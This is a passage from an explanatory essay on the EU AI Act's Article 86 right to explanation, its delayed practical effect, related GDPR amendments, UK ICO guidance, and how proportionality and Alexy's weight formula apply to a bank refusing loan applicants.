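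Article 86 of the AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, gives people a right to an explanation from the organisation that used an AI system to make a decision about them. It applies when the decision is based on the output of certain high-risk systems, has legal or similarly significant effects, and in the person's view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, and other laws may restrict it.

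Annex III of the Act lists the relevant systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, so the refused applicant would qualify. But it excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so if the bank's fraud detector froze a customer's account, that customer might have to rely on the GDPR instead.

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (BEUC, the European consumer organisation, 2026) argues that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge a decision effectively. This reading is plausible because the Court read the GDPR's right to explanation in much the same way.

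### Whether Article 86 applies yet

The right to explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act formally applies, but in December 2026 hardly anyone can use it. Most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the latest amendments kept this general date. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains those amendments, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and has been in force since 27 July. It left Article 86 unchanged but postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. For systems in Annex III, those rules now start on 2 December 2027, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same date.

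Until then, no system officially counts as high-risk. The Commission foresaw this in December 2025, when the delay was only a proposal. In slides for national delegations, circulated in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025), it explained that rules such as Article 86 may already apply but "do not yet have practical effect", because nobody is subject to them.

The Act may not help the bank's applicants even after December 2027. Under the amended Article 111, it covers high-risk systems already in use before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) Read literally, this means a bank could keep an old lending system and owe no explanation under Article 86. The bank would also have a reason not to redesign the system, even if a new design would protect past borrowers better.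 Applicants would still have their rights under the GDPR.

People have already tried to use Article 86 in court. In November 2024, a court in Sofia referred questions to the Court of Justice of the EU from a dispute between the phone company Yettel and a customer (Official Journal, *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sofiyski rayonen sad (Bulgaria)*, 2025). The questions include whether a court can demand the source code and whether a human reviewer has to be a judge (Covington, *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making*, 2025). In May 2026, Smith concluded that neither this case nor a second one could succeed on the basis of Article 86 yet (*First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, 2026).

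The GDPR may change as well. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments that included changes to Article 22 and to the definition of personal data, which determines whose information the law protects. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a draft from the Council of the European Union that appeared to drop both changes (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). In April 2026, the Council presidency confirmed in a note that the new definition was still excluded. The text remained a draft in late May, when the presidency circulated the Council's *Presidency revised compromise text on the Digital Omnibus* (2026).

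One amendment that did pass settles a different trade-off, between privacy and detecting bias. The GDPR gives data about people's ethnicity extra protection, but the new Article 4a of the AI Act lets developers use such data to check for bias if other data, including artificial data, wouldn't work. They must also restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The Commission had wanted to allow this use where it was "necessary", but the adopted text requires it to be "strictly necessary".

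### The British regulator's advice

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office addresses trade-offs earlier, before anyone has complained. In its guidance on AI and data protection, first published in 2020, it asks organisations to identify trade-offs when they design or buy a system and to look for technical ways to reduce them. They should also settle who has the authority to decide, record the reasons and review the decision regularly. One trade-off the Office discusses is that explanations can expose personal data or commercial secrets.

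An organisation that can measure both values can plot its options on a graph, for example of accuracy against privacy. After it rules out any system that another beats on both, the remaining systems form a curve along which more privacy always means less accuracy. The organisation still has to choose a point on that curve.

The guidance isn't binding. The regulator put it under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025, so a British bank should look for a newer version before relying on it.

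### Proportionality, step by step

The Court of Justice told national authorities to weigh explanation against confidentiality "in accordance with the principle of proportionality". Courts in Europe and elsewhere use this principle to decide whether someone may restrict a right. Legal scholars usually divide it into four steps. Suppose the bank wants to give refused applicants no reasons at all.

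**Legitimate aim.** The bank needs an acceptable purpose. Protecting past borrowers qualifies, and so does preventing fraud. Avoiding complaints doesn't.

**Suitability** requires that withholding reasons help achieve that purpose. If attackers can identify borrowers just as well from the system's decisions alone, withholding reasons doesn't protect the borrowers, and the bank fails this requirement.

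Under the necessity test, the bank may withhold an explanation only if no milder measure would work as well. It could instead name the main factors, send the letter securely and limit how often anyone may ask. Evidence from data like the bank's suggests that these steps would protect borrowers almost as well as giving no explanation.

At the **balance** step, the benefit must justify the loss. Telling applicants nothing clearly fails this step, because they lose any real chance to contest the refusal, while the borrowers gain a small reduction in an already small risk.

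A narrower restriction, such as never showing applicants real borrowers' records, would pass much more easily.

The word "almost" in the third step causes a problem. Saying nothing protects borrowers best, so if a milder measure has to be exactly as effective, silence always passes the necessity test. If a slightly less effective measure is good enough, the judge has to decide how much protection the borrowers can fairly lose for the applicant's sake, which is a judgement about balance that belongs in the next step.

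### Whether the last step only repeats the problem

Critics of proportionality object that its final step requires judges to weigh competing values against each other, which the first three steps were supposed to spare them. The American judge Antonin Scalia made a similar complaint about balancing tests in 1988, comparing them to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. If explanation and privacy have no common scale, a judge can't weigh them any better than the bank's developers could.

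The German legal theorist Robert Alexy tried to make the step more exact with a formula. In simplified notation, it is

(I₁ × A₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × A₂ × R₂).

Here I₁ is how seriously withholding an explanation would damage the applicant's right to one, and I₂ is how seriously giving it would damage the borrowers' privacy. Each is light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). A is the general importance of each right, and R is the reliability of the evidence, from 1 (certain) down to ¼. If the result is above 1, the applicant's right prevails.

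Suppose both rights are equally important in general, and silence certainly does the applicant serious damage, so the numerator is 4. If a judge considers the damage to borrowers light and the evidence for it only plausible, the denominator is 1 × ½ and the result is 8. Another judge, who thinks any exposure of a borrower is serious and has no doubt that it will happen, gets 4/4, a tie. The judges use the same formula but disagree about the grades, just as the developers agreed on every score but disagreed about the weight.

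So the criticism is right about the last step, but it is weaker as an objection to the whole test, because many bad restrictions fail earlier. A bank that hides its reasons to avoid complaints fails at the first step, and one whose secrecy protects nobody fails at the second, so nobody has to weigh explanation against privacy. The test also requires whoever restricts a right to give reasons that others can challenge. Under the GDPR, a law that restricts access must respect the essence of people's rights, whatever the balancing would favour.

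### Company, regulator, court or public

The last step depends on judgement, so it matters who makes that judgement. The bank knows its system best and has to choose a design before anyone complains. But Dun & Bradstreet's account of its own scoring appeared to contradict the score it had given the phone operator, which is a good reason not to rely on a company's own claims about what it must hide. The documentation that the European Guidelines recommend helps only if somebody outside the company reads it.

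A regulator can see the formula, the borrowers' data and the letters together, and can compare one bank with another. Courts have to give reasons and hear both sides, but they are slow and mostly help people who can afford to keep litigating. CK needed two rounds of litigation. Past borrowers would find it even harder to go to court, because they may never learn that an explanation exposed them.

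Parliaments have the best claim to set general limits, since voters can remove their members. In Article 4a, for example, lawmakers set a limit in advance and attached conditions to it. But lawmakers can't foresee every case, such as the fisherman's, and the Court objected to the Austrian rule because it decided every case beforehand.

The last group who might decide these trade-offs is the people affected by them. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, tried to measure what users want. They recruited 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia for a discrete choice experiment, a market research method that infers from people's choices how much they value each feature of a product. The features were 11 ethical principles common in AI guidelines, and the products were AI systems for medicine, finance and education.

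Participants generally cared most about privacy, justice and fairness, and transparency, and least about sustainability and solidarity. Preferences differed considerably between countries and between uses, which is evidence against a single worldwide ranking. Carroll and colleagues also sorted participants into four groups. The largest, 47% of the sample, showed no particular preference for any principle except responsibility. The researchers call this group "ethically disengaged" and take the result as support for regulation. They may be right that these people would rather leave ethics to someone accountable, but some may have found the choices too abstract.

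The bank can't use these results to choose between privacy and transparency, because both came near the top. The study is even less help with harm prevention and robustness, because the list of principles it used puts safety, security and the prevention of harm under one heading.

The experiment also questioned people as users, a group that loosely includes refused applicants but not past borrowers. Even if 90% of applicants wanted to see the records of similar borrowers, that would not give the bank the right to disclose them. People's answers also depend on what they know. Few survey participants will have heard of membership inference, and someone who learned how it works might rank privacy higher for a hospital's model and lower for a bank's.

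Preferences are still useful evidence for whoever decides. A regulator can learn from them that a German patient and an American borrower may want different things, and a bank can learn that its customers would accept a shorter letter in return for a quick review. To get answers it could act on, the bank would have to show its actual designs to something like a citizens' jury that included past borrowers and refused applicants.
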